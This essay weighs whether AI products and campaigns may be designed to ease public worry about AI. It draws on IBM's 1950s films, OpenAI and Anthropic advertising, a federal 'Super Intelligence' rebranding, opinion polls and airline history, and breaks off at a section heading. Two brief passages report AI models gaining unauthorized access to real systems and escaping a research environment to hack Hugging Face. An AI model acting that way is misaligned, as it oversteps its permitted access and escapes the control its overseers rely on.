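# Is It Legitimate to Design AI Products to Reassure the Public About AI?

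## What it means to design AI to reassure people

Reassurance by design means using a product's persona, look or framing to try to lower people's concern about artificial intelligence (AI). A chatbot's persona is the consistent character it presents through its name, voice, tone and manners. Framing means emphasizing some aspects of the facts over others, whether in advertising, in the choice of words or on the product's own screens. Many developers also use anthropomorphic design, which gives a machine human-like features such as a name, a face, a voice or expressions of feeling.

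The makers of the best-known chatbots, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), make choices of this kind all the time. Many of those choices have nothing to do with fear, since a chatbot has to have some tone. The question of legitimacy arises because many people are worried about AI while experts still disagree about how dangerous it is. A designer who eases exaggerated worry does people a favor, but if the worry is about right or too small, the designer has talked them out of something they had good reason to feel. Some people think reassurance is a legitimate aim of design and others think it is not. A middle position is that it is legitimate only as far as the evidence about AI's dangers supports it.

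In this debate, public concern means how worried people are about AI as a technology, which is different from how far they trust one product. A person can rely on ChatGPT for recipes and still dread what AI will do to the job market. Cohen (2026), in *Far From Reassuring*, observed that Americans were adopting AI and loathing it at the same time.

### Four aims behind one friendly feature

Suppose a chatbot greets its user by name, in a warm voice, and makes a small joke. Its designers may just want it to be pleasant to use, or they may want the user to trust it and prefer it to a competitor's. They may want the user to worry less about AI in general, or they may want fewer voters to demand that governments regulate AI. The greeting looks the same in every case, and the designers can have several of these aims at once.

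Trust in a single product is easy to document, because companies talk about it freely. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* promised to keep advertising out of conversations with the company's chatbot and said that Anthropic wanted users to trust Claude. The company also ran four darkly comic films during the 2026 Super Bowl, in which product placements hijack people's conversations with an AI. The films targeted OpenAI, which was introducing a version of ChatGPT with advertisements. Mother London, the agency behind the films, reports in *Anthropic* that searches for Claude rose sevenfold and that the app climbed from 41st to 7th in the App Store rankings. These figures measure one brand's success against others. The films may even have made some viewers more worried about AI, since they showed a machine selling things to people who had come to it for help.

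Every AI company benefits when public concern about AI in general falls, so a company that paid for this alone would also be helping its competitors. The effort will therefore probably come mainly from firms so large that the industry's reputation is nearly their own, or from groups that the industry funds jointly. There are examples of both. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a 6,500-word essay on the good that AI could do. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), a hostile but informative article, treated the essay as one of several attempts by executives to answer the public backlash with better messaging.

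The jointly funded groups are more openly political. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American campaign organization that may spend unlimited sums on elections, with an affiliated nonprofit called Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the nonprofit would run advertisements for the industry's legislative program, above all for federal rather than state regulation. Whether that would mean less regulation depends on the federal law. By the following May, the industry was trying to direct public attention to AI's possibilities and away from its pitfalls, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026). In August the nonprofit had about $50 million and was turning to the fight over data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches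 data center push in battleground states* (2026) names Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin as the first targets. None of this involves a friendly product, but it shows that the industry spends money to shape regulation through public opinion, so it is not far-fetched to suggest that a product's design might serve the same aim.

The dispute about legitimacy is over designing AI products to make people less worried about AI and less likely to demand regulation. Any manufacturer wants its product to be pleasant and trusted, and users can check that impression by using the product for a month. But a good experience with a chatbot doesn't show them how large the wider dangers of AI are, and those dangers affect people who never use one.

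A warm style can serve all four aims, so it is not evidence of which one a company had. Better evidence is what the people who ordered the work said they wanted, or how they measured its success. It also helps to know whether the message was about one product or AI as a whole.

### IBM and *The Information Machine*

Computer makers faced a worried public long before chatbots existed. In the 1950s IBM dominated the young American computer industry, and people commonly associated its room-sized machines with nuclear weapons systems, according to an essay on AI advertising in Mother Jones. In 1956 the company's new chief executive, Thomas Watson Jr., hired the industrial designer Eliot Noyes to give IBM a consistent style across everything from trademarks to buildings. Noyes brought in the husband-and-wife designers Charles and Ray Eames, already famous for their furniture, and asked them for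 a film. The result was *The Information Machine*, an animated short that IBM showed in its pavilion at the 1958 Brussels World's Fair. (The Mother Jones essay dates the request itself to 1958, but Eames Foundation's *The Information Machine* gives 1957 as the year in which the Eameses made the film.)

The film starts with primitive man and ends with computer simulation. In between, according to *The Information machine* by the Australian film museum ACMI, it presents the computer as a logical extension of a human desire to connect and relate things. Schuldenfrei, a scholar of the Eameses' films, describes how the Eameses show an orrery, a mechanical model of the planets, as a device that helped people think, and then introduce data processors as tools for calculations that had grown too large and complex. The characters have round, friendly faces. This is framing in the strict sense, because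 even if every statement in such a story is true, a viewer who accepts it sees the computer as the latest in a long line of tools rather than as military equipment.

Gizmodo's *Charles and Ray Eames Explain the Computer Revolution* states without qualification that IBM ordered the film because people were afraid of computers, and that the company turned to Charles and Ray Eames to counter a public relations nightmare. Turri, a design consultant who collected several hundred objects from the program, is more cautious in *IBM and the Transformation of Corporate Design* (2024). He writes that the public misunderstood computing "if not somewhat feared" it, and that IBM had a clear opportunity to shape opinion. He adds that Noyes hired his designers partly to influence how Americans saw the value of computing to society. But neither Turri nor the Mother Jones essay quotes an IBM document that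 gives fear as the reason, and the Eames Foundation calls the film simply an introduction to the electronic computer.

There is firmer support for the more modest claim that IBM was trying to change how people saw computers. Schuldenfrei finds that IBM had earlier tied its public image closely to the products it manufactured, and that the Eameses' work led to significant shifts in its public relations. IBM paid for a film about computers in general, with no particular machine to sell. This made commercial sense because the reputation of computers was very largely IBM's own. Later writers have inferred, reasonably, that IBM wanted to reduce fear rather than increase understanding or prestige.

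It is even harder to say whether the campaign worked. The partnership lasted about twenty years, and millions of people saw the IBM pavilion at the 1964 New York World's Fair. Turri credits the program with a massive impact on public perception. His evidence is the collection, which includes brochures, postcards and press kits that IBM sent out. These can't show what people thought before and after receiving them.

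### OpenAI's films with almost no technology in them

OpenAI's first advertisement, a 60-second spot in February 2025, presented ChatGPT as the next great human invention. Its campaign later that year was much quieter. According to Campaign Asia's *OpenAI launches new ChatGPT campaign inspired by everyday moments*, the director Miles Jay shot a series of 30-second films on 35mm stock and set them to indie and 1980s songs. ChatGPT helps a young man cook for a date in "Dish," another manage a pull-up after following an eight-week plan in "Pull Up," and a brother take his sister to the Blue Ridge Mountains in "Road Trip."

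ChatGPT hardly appears in the films. According to the Mother Jones essay, nobody in them uses a phone or a computer, or stops to consult anything. The character's request appears only as text over the picture, followed by the answer. Earlier advertisements that showed people using the technology sometimes went badly. Google withdrew one in which a father asks Gemini to write his young daughter's letter to an Olympic athlete she admires, because viewers disliked it so much. After that, advertisers had good reason not to show the technology on screen.

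The essay interprets the campaign as a message that viewers have nothing to fear. It quotes the writer Vauhini Vara, who thinks it "can't be coincidental" that advertisements normalizing AI appear just when people are saying how abnormal they find it. *Tired of soulless tech branding?*, an article on the trade site Creative Bloq, also connected the films to mounting concern, but approved of them as a clever change of tone. In the essay, Alex Hanna, co-author of the critical book *The AI Con*, offers a simpler explanation, which is that AI companies do not yet earn enough to cover their spending, so they advertise to create demand.

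OpenAI's account is closer to Hanna's. Kate Rouch, its chief marketing officer, wrote that the company wanted to show how people already used ChatGPT so that others would find new uses for it. OpenAI's head of marketing in Britain talked to Creative Boom about "everyday magic." In It's Nice That's *OpenAI's series of ad campaigns are 30 second odes to movie endings*, a member of the outside agency said each film focuses on an outcome most people can relate to, which would explain the missing screens without reference to fear.

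OpenAI (2025) went a little further when it introduced Rouch on its own forum, describing her work as building a brand that "makes AI feel accessible, inspiring, and useful." The description refers to AI rather than ChatGPT. Still, a technology can feel accessible without feeling safe. Vara's argument from timing is also weak on its own, because concern about AI has been high for years and almost any campaign would have coincided with it. There is good evidence that OpenAI wanted more people to use ChatGPT more often, and fair evidence that it cared how AI in general comes across, but the claim that it set out to calm people is the critics' inference.

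### Anthropic's two campaigns

Anthropic launched its first brand campaign, "Keep thinking," in September 2025. The 90-second film opens with a falling piano, a blacked-out city and a speeding ambulance, while a voice repeats that there has never been a worse time. Then the pace slows as people dance, climb and fix bicycles, and the voice says there has never been a better time to have a problem. Claude appears as thin white lines that trace the climbers' routes and the dancers' limbs. The Mother Jones essay argues that these lines show the influence of the Eames films, and that a New York pop-up event where the company banned phones reflects the same wish to detach AI from its unpopular associations.

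Most of what Anthropic published about the campaign concerns customers. The launch announcement, which the trade magazine Creative Salon printed as *Anthropic Positions 'Claude' as the Problem Solver's AI Of Choice*, addresses developers, researchers and businesses, and mentions that Claude has 300,000 business customers. Adpulp's skeptical review, *Claude.AI is the AI for problem solvers*, called the film essentially an argument for a product disguised as a comment on the times. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* described the campaign as an attempt to position Claude as a safe AI for hard problems, which is also a claim about the product.

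But the announcement also quotes Felix Richter, global chief creative officer of the agency, Mother, who says the film "reframes AI as the solution rather than another threat." This is the closest that the makers of these commercial campaigns come on record to admitting reassurance by design, because it names both AI as a whole and the perception that the film should change. It is limited evidence, since Richter works for the agency and not for Anthropic, and people often make large claims in promotional copy. In the same text, Andrew Stirk, Anthropic's head of brand marketing, described the campaign differently, as a promise to the industry "that we must build AI responsibly." A fair reading is that the film's makers did intend to change how AI appears, and Anthropic published their description of it, but the main aim was to sell Claude.

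The second campaign is about public worry. Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions," released in July 2026, is a collage of recorded questions. At first the speakers are anxious, and they ask whether people can trust AI, who will hit the brakes, and what work would mean if most jobs disappeared. About halfway through, the questions turn hopeful, and speakers ask whether AI could make them better teachers or cure diseases. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) explained that the company had surveyed 52,000 Americans and 81,000 Claude users about their hopes and fears. The company asked the public to send in more questions and promised to report what it was doing about them, including where it fell short.

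Critics focused on who was asking the questions. Fast Company's *Advertising isn't the answer to Anthropic's hard questions* finds the questions compelling but "a bit rich" from a company that is rapidly advancing the technology. The article cites an Instagram comment that accuses the film of shifting to optimism in its second half to dupe people. It also says that any AI company faces a bind, because a playful advertisement trivializes the issues and a serious one looks disingenuous. Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* notes that the film offers questions rather than answers.

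This case is harder to classify than the others. The film is clearly about concern over AI in general, and the company says that addressing such concerns is its job. But "addressing" a worry may mean answering it, acting on its cause, or making it go away. A promise to track concrete actions suggests the first two meanings, while the title and the shift from fear to hope at the midpoint suggest the third. Still, spending half the film on people's fears would be an odd choice if the only aim were to calm them.

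Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since argued against using advertising to reassure people about AI. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei's warnings about AI had fed the public backlash and urged him to be a more positive advocate for his industry, as Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Willison (2026) reproduces part of Amodei's reply. Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he blamed a long decline of trust in companies and governments. He did not think "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin" would win that trust back, but wrote that "actually curing cancer" would. He therefore shared Baker's goal of improving public feeling about AI but disagreed about how to reach it. Anthropic had released its own film about hope roughly five weeks earlier. The film and the reply can be reconciled,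 since the film is not all positive spin, but the reply does not show what the filmmakers intended.

### The White House renames the technology

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," or SI, in their correspondence, websites and reports, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. But the order defines the new term as whatever existing federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. This is an almost pure example of framing, because the name changed while the technology it refers to stayed the same.

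Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that Trump signed the order after a White House summit with technology executives. Leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a separate "White House Accord on Super Intelligence." Lawler (2026), in *Trump, CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, found that their enthusiasm for the name varied. Nvidia's Jensen Huang used it repeatedly, had begun calling data centers "superintelligence factories," and corrected himself when he said "AI." Elon Musk of xAI also corrected himself mid-sentence, but other executives went on saying "AI." Company representatives would not comment on the record. In private, some were generally supportive and planned to use "SI" with the president and federal agencies, while others did not expect it to spread any further.

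So far it hasn't. In a YouGov poll that Lawler cites, from the week of the order, 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence." A month later, the older term still led Google searches in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026). In early December, Giella found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments, and California's governor had ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence."

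The intention to change how people see the whole technology is explicit here. The order's stated purpose is to reflect AI's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities," and Trump complained that "artificial" made the technology sound like a hoax. Those statements are about making people more impressed with AI. They don't mention worry, and a person can become more impressed and more frightened at the same time. The motive of reassurance comes from Lawler, who reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley fear the backlash will hamper AI's development. He reads the label as an attempt to evoke the promise of AI without the baggage. Lawler is a well-placed reporter and his interpretation is plausible, but the order doesn't state that motive.

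"Super intelligent" was a strange choice of name if the aim was to calm people. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI systems, and the administration had given that name to existing products. Trump himself remarked in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and needed a little care. *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, by the essayist David Litt (2026), objected on other grounds, arguing that the language around AI already stressed intelligence too much and artifice too little. The YouGov figures do not settle whether the name soothes or alarms people, because the poll asked which term they preferred without asking how worried the new one made them.

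### How worried the public is

Americans have become more concerned about AI. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image* (Tangermann, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026. It found that 52% felt more concern than excitement about AI's growing role in everyday life, compared with 37% in 2021. For the first time, more than half of people under 30 also felt this way. Most respondents (71%) expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next two decades, while 5% expected it to increase the number.

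In October 2026, 64% of Americans told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people wanted to slow development, not stop it. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. People in much of Asia are more enthusiastic about AI than people in Europe and North America, so American views are not typical of the world.

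These numbers combine largely unrelated worries. Someone who objects to a data center next door, someone who expects to lose a job and someone who fears that humanity will lose control of its machines may all answer "more concerned than excited." An advertisement that shows AI helping a cook doesn't directly address any of those worries, but it may still change people's answers. Concern also rose during the campaigns described above, though it might have risen even more without them. Only controlled experiments can separate the effect of friendly design from that of everything else in the news.

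### Why the risk counts as contested

A contested risk is one whose size informed experts dispute, leaving no agreed figure for judging public concern. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines discovered long ago that voicing fears about themselves does more harm than silence, and that AI executives should take note. But anyone can judge whether airline passengers worry too much by counting flights and crashes, while no such count exists for the possibility that people lose control of AI systems far more capable than today's.

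The people who build AI disagree about it in public, sometimes within one company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build ever better successors. Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, had written in August that it was surprising to find the talk of many AI developers "so filled with doom," and that everyone could share in the abundance to come. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since Wang was warning about development without constraints and Zuckerberg was complaining about a mood, but they would leave a reader with very different levels of concern. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI.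 None of these speakers quantified the danger. All of them have money at stake, which is one reason it is hard to know how much to infer from a company's warnings.

The dispute is mainly about how large the risk is and where it leads, and much less about whether anything has gone wrong. Anthropic itself reported three incidents in July 2026 in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. One expert may see such incidents as early signs of what stronger systems will do on a larger scale, and another may see them as faults that engineers will find and fix, as they have with other technologies. Until there is enough evidence to tell which view is right, nobody can show that 52% is too many or too few worried Americans by comparing it with a known level of danger. A company or government that tries to lower the figure has therefore already taken a side in the dispute.

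## The case that reassurance is a legitimate goal

Taking a side in a dispute is not wrong in itself, and people who want to calm the public about AI can give reasons. Some are based on older fears, such as the fear of flying, and others on what designers and campaigners already do. The hardest question for all these arguments is who gets to decide that the public is too afraid.

### Fear can do harm

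People who are afraid of a safe thing may choose a more dangerous one. In her newspaper column *I Dare Say*, Parry (1946) complained about sensible people who swore off flying after each crash, then took a far greater risk by driving on icy highways. Modern figures support her even more strongly. According to the National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes*, 321 people died in American civil aviation accidents in 2024, none of them in accidents involving a scheduled commercial airline. Persuading a nervous traveler to take a scheduled flight instead of a long drive probably does that person a favor.

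Medicine offers a similar case. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) cites research in which AI recognized tumors accurately. If patients refuse such a tool because films have made them afraid of AI, they may lose its benefit without becoming any safer. But caution about medical AI is sometimes justified. The article also cites a review warning that AI could weaken doctors' judgment, and a study in which some patients wanted a human to stay involved. Those patients set a sensible condition on the tool's use rather than refusing it.

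Fear does this kind of harm only if it stops people from using something useful, and often it doesn't. Gioino mentions a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trusted AI only rarely or sometimes, even as AI use kept rising. Similarly, according to the Holmes Report's *Fear of Flying* (1989), 64% of Americans thought air travel had become less safe over the previous five years, but there was no sign that it was becoming less popular.

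When a patient refuses a good tool, the obvious remedy is to show them how well it performs. Making them less worried about AI in general is much blunter, because it also reduces worries about jobs or loss of control, which an accurate scan does nothing to resolve.

### Schneier and the baby bracelets

The security expert Bruce Schneier had often mocked what he calls security theater, measures designed primarily to make people feel safer. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) describes an exception he made after visiting friends with a newborn in the hospital. Every baby there wore an ankle bracelet with a radio tag, which set off an alarm if someone carried the baby through the maternity ward's doors.

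About 233 babies had been abducted this way in the United States in 22 years. With four million births a year, that made the chance about 1 in 375,000. One American baby in 145 died in infancy, so infant death was roughly 2,600 times more likely. Schneier concluded that the hospital used the bracelets mainly as a cheap way to help mothers relax when they had to let doctors take their babies away for tests.

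Schneier argues that security is both a reality, which people can calculate, and a feeling, which may not match it. People make good decisions about security when the two match. If they feel less safe than they are, a measure that only makes them feel safer brings them closer to the truth. Schneier applied this to the tamper-resistant packaging that drug makers introduced in the 1980s after highly publicized poisonings. A poisoner with a syringe could get through the seal, but the packaging brought the public's fear closer to the actual risk, which was minimal. He even defended posting National Guard troops without bullets in airports after the attacks of September 11, 2001. By the same reasoning, a developer could use a friendly persona to calm people who fear AI more than the danger warrants.

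The bracelets may have offered some real protection. In 2005 a manufacturer said its tags had helped staff recover a baby taken from a nursery in Charlotte, North Carolina, although Shostack + Friends Blog's *No Child Left Untagged* (2005) remarked that the story read like a press release. If the story is true, mothers had some reason to feel safer, and the bracelets are easier to defend than a warm tone of voice, which doesn't protect anyone.

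Schneier also thought that security theater was usually a bad trade-off. He wrote that politicians and corporations typically use it to make people feel safer without doing "the hard work of actually making us secure." He could defend the bracelets because he knew the abduction rate and could show that the mothers' fear was out of proportion to the risk, but nobody has such a rate for the worst things that AI might do.

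Hospitals also differ from AI because reassuring a mother doesn't make abduction more likely, since the alarms and the hospital's other precautions stay in place. Public concern about AI helps push companies and governments to take precautions, so reducing it could increase the danger.

### Is the fear of AI excessive?

Hilliard and colleagues conclude that the threat of AI taking over is low, citing a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction, while AI experts gave it 3%. They call public alarm "mass hysteria" and give as an example the open letter, signed by almost 34,000 people, that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. They blame the alarm on films, negative news coverage and, above all, a lack of education about AI. Their stated aim is to calm anxiety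 aroused by fiction.

Their practical advice is much better than this diagnosis. They propose a framework for reducing the "actual and perceptual" threat of AI together, and very little of it concerns image. They want developers to explain their systems, monitor them throughout their use and reduce the risks they find. They want lawmakers to pass AI laws and judges to hold violators to account. They also want ordinary users to learn about AI and look for balanced views of it, and academics to study whether companies' self-governance works. Most of these steps would be worth taking even if they calmed nobody. They come closer to image-making when they advise developers to word their explanations carefully to avoid causing new concerns.

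The forecasts don't show that the public is too worried. A 3% chance of killing eight billion people means an expected 240 million deaths, and few people would board a plane with a 3% chance of crashing. The experts' figure is also nearly eight times the superforecasters', so the risk is contested. Many worried people are thinking about their jobs rather than extinction. The article notes that global unemployment fell between 2021 and 2022 while more companies adopted AI, but that was mostly before ChatGPT was released. Two of its three authors work at Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services, though they declare no conflict of interest.

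### What the airlines did

Airlines spent decades trying to make people less afraid of their whole industry. Gioino draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s American carriers had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because any of these might make people think of a crash. Popp's article *Commercial pacification*, which covers the 1920s to the 1970s, describes how advertisers treated fear of flying as a marketing problem. People who profit from calming customers can easily come to see fear as a defect in the customer. The advertisers believed that fear of flying was feminine and a sign of an underdeveloped psyche, according to *Rick Popp on Airline Advertising, Fear of Flight*, a summary from his university, UWM.

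The airlines used their staff for the same purpose. In 1930 Steve Stimpson, a manager at Boeing Air Transport, reasoned that nonchalant young women who flew constantly would convince the public that flying was safe, and that men would be ashamed to look scared in front of them. Time magazine reported that Boeing hired eight hostesses that May and that American airlines had 270 of them by the later 1930s. This is a clear example of reassurance by design, because Stimpson's recorded aim was to reassure people about flying in general. Most people in the business credited the hostesses with much of the public's confidence, though that was only their opinion.

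The airlines also discouraged each other from discussing danger. In the late 1930s American Airlines advertised a "low-level" route to California, and United's president, W. A. Patterson, took this as a hint that his own route was less safe. According to Time, the hint broke the industry's "united front against anti-flying psychology." Patterson advertised in reply that United flew over fewer miles of mountains and that its highest point was lower. He apparently got that result by defining the route narrowly, which left out a 12,473-foot peak near which a United plane had crashed in October. The two presidents then had dinner and reached an agreement. American would probably go back to advertising things like speed, comfort and hostesses. Both companies had been arguing in their own interest, but travelers would now hear less about which route was safer.

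Linshi (2015), in *Why Airlines Don't Talk About Safety In Their Ads*, writes that airlines often mentioned safety in early advertisements and stopped only after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Pan Am had just been advertising itself as the safest and most secure airline. So for much of the twentieth century, carriers seem to have combined comforting words about safety with a ban on pictures that might suggest danger.

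Fear of flying was reasonable when airlines began reassuring the public, and their reassurance became accurate because flying became safer. According to Time's summary of a Commerce Department report on the second half of 1929, someone who flew 10,000 miles a year on scheduled planes might expect to die in the 106th year, or about one death per million miles. Fly the Branded Skies' *Why safety isn't safe*, an article on airline advertising, gives a similar figure for 1929 and puts the modern rate at one death per two billion passenger-miles, which is 2,000 times lower. Much of the improvement came by 1939, when nine airline passengers died over about 733 million passenger-miles, or one for every 81 million. Time credited training, supervision, operating rules and technology.

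Fear of flying may have helped make flying safer. Time estimated that a crash cost an airline about $300,000 in the 1930s, including $200,000 in damage claims and lost business. After five crashes in two months in the far West, traffic on United's Pacific Coast route fell by half for a while. Losing customers after every crash gives an industry a strong reason to prevent the next one, and airlines would have had less reason to do so if their passengers had been perfectly reassured.

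The precedent also depends heavily on the government's role. By 1930, federal officials were publishing the odds of a crash. The Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Memorandum Concerning Air Carrier Operations Safety Procedure* (1938) shows that the agency's Air Safety Board attended a two-day conference with the airlines on operating procedures. Half a century later, the airlines' trade association told the Holmes Report that it preferred to publicize government statistics because a third party was more credible. The government could also act when an airline's reassurance was false. In the 1990s, Kiwi International Air Lines boasted of its "perfect safety record," and a few years later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shut it down for safety violations.

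American AI companies face much weaker supervision. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop must follow more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn adds that a California law has made this less true, though it still holds at the federal level.

Amodei cited the FAA's aviation rules as evidence that safety regulation doesn't destroy an industry, according to the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒's *Anthropic執行長直指AI信任危機 非溝通問題* (2026). He proposed requiring outside evaluation of every model trained with large amounts of computing power and giving the government power to halt unsafe releases. If such a system existed and worked, AI companies could point to its findings, as airlines point to their regulators'. Without such a system, an AI company that followed Gioino's advice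 to stop talking about safety would be copying the airlines' advertising but lack the supervision that made it tolerable.

### Comfort as an ordinary aim of design

Designers of all kinds try to make people comfortable, and nobody expects a hospital to frighten patients with its decor so that they will think harder about surgery. Any manner a company chooses for a chatbot, including a cold or menacing one, will probably affect how people feel. Developers already adjust warmth to suit the audience. Kahn reports, for example, that OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers restricts romantic or overly human-like interactions.

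Anthropic's film "There's hope in hard questions" shows the effect a bleak style can have. Gioino describes opening images that include a burning house, a crowd under facial recognition, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first thought it was a parody. Gioino thinks ordinary viewers came away thinking that all AI companies were ushering in a dystopia. She offers no audience research, but if warm images can change people's feelings, images of tombstones presumably can too.

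The fact that no style is neutral is a weak defense of reassurance, because aiming for an effect is different from being unable to avoid it. A dentist may play soft music to help patients sit through treatment, but patients would have reason to object if the dentist played it to discourage questions about the risks of the anesthetic. Similarly, people may need a chatbot to be pleasant in order to use it comfortably, but they don't need to be less worried about AI as a whole. The argument from comfort therefore justifies friendly personas but not the further aim of lowering public concern.

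### Campaigns that raise concern

Other people design messages to make the public more worried about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act. Two of its four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over the risks of AI. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about human extinction did worst. The method ranks messages against each other, so it doesn't show how many people would sign a petition or contact a representative.

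The authors take the risk of extinction seriously, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those subjects move people. They hope this will create demand for policies that reduce AI's risks in general. They also recommend using the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Their example is the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager, after conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that such a story leads people to think these deaths are more common than they may be, but they consider vivid stories of present-day harm useful for the cause "regardless of how common they may be."

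If campaigners may choose stories that raise concern, it seems unfair to forbid a company to choose a voice that lowers it. Anyone who would forbid only the lowering of concern is assuming that the public is not worried enough. Companies may also have a commercial motive to raise concern, just as they may have one to lower it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that only Anthropic could easily meet. Amodei answers that the rules his company supports often exempt smaller developers, as Kahn reports.

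However, both sides may be in the wrong. A campaign that knowingly makes a harm look more common than it is does something wrong, but that doesn't entitle a company to mislead people in the other direction. The two sides also differ in openness. Someone who reads a petition knows it is meant to persuade them, and Trippenbach and colleagues published their methods for anyone to criticize. But someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form hasn't come to hear a case about the dangers of AI, and may meet the same soothing persona every day. This difference would largely disappear if the company ran an advertisement openly arguing that AI is safer than people think. The demand for equal treatment is therefore a good defense of open campaigning by AI companies, but not of using a product's persona for the same purpose.

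### Developers who think the public is mistaken

A developer who has studied the risks of AI and sincerely thinks that people exaggerate them has a right to say so. Developers know things about their systems that outsiders don't, and if the optimists among them kept quiet, the public would hear only from the pessimists. Zuckerberg exercised this right in his August essay, where readers could check his claims and opponents could answer them. The right to speak is a much weaker justification for giving an AI product a reassuring persona, because a warm voice contains no claim about the size of the danger that anyone could check or answer.

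Sincerity is also hard to judge from outside. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, recalls that Amodei once predicted that AI could wipe out half of white-collar jobs but has since toned this down. Altman changed his message in a similar way, and both men's companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the two changed their forecasts because of new evidence or because a more cheerful forecast suits a company looking for investors.

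Even a sincere developer may be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its training for two weeks, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI had also judged that an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. A company that has had to stop its own training is poorly placed to tell people that they worry too much, though an optimist can reply that it noticed the problem and stopped, as it should.

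It is hard to find a better judge. Independent experts disagree with each other, and elected governments have the authority to decide but face pressure from an industry that spends heavily on politics. Defenders of reassurance can fairly reply that nobody waits for an agreed estimate before speaking, and that critics of AI also act on their own estimates. That is a much stronger reason to let developers publish and argue for their estimates than to let them build those estimates into a product whose users never see the reasoning.

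### Amodei's explanation of distrust

Reassurance may be legitimate and still not work. Amodei argued along these lines against a marketing campaign in his August reply to his critics. In a passage Willison reproduces, he said "by far the most accurate criticism" of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He thought most people now found the promise that AI would cure cancer deceptive. According to 商傳媒, he considered public skepticism rational because people had felt AI's costs and risks before its benefits. He promised that, until the benefits arrived, he would talk honestly about the risks. According to Ma, he believed honesty would damage public trust no more than distracting people from dangers they already sensed, and might damage it less.

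Others doubted that results would be enough. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an OpenAI employee's reply that drug companies constantly deliver advances and remain among the least trusted businesses. People also judge companies, she wrote, on their prices, lobbying, secrecy and how they share the gains. Amodei's own explanation strengthens this objection, because if the distrust is older than the AI companies' promises, keeping those promises may not remove it. Constantin also points out that Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at an expected value of $2 trillion, a price that depended almost entirely on future results. Telling people to wait for those results therefore also benefited the company.

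Curing cancer would prove that AI is useful, but not that people can control it. A new drug would therefore give the public little reason to worry less about most of AI's dangers. Visible precautions are better evidence of control. In 1989 the Israeli airline El Al asked passengers on international flights to arrive two hours early, twice the usual time, because its security checks were more extensive. Its American publicist told the Holmes Report that the airline avoided boasting about safety. Passengers could see the guards, and most accepted the wait because they knew it made them safer.

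## The case that it is not

One objection to reassurance by design starts from the fact that a chatbot's warm voice, unlike the guards El Al's passengers could see, gives its user no reason to feel safe. Other objections concern who is doing the reassuring, or how it affects public decisions about AI. Someone can reject any one of these objections and still accept the others.

### The charge of manipulation

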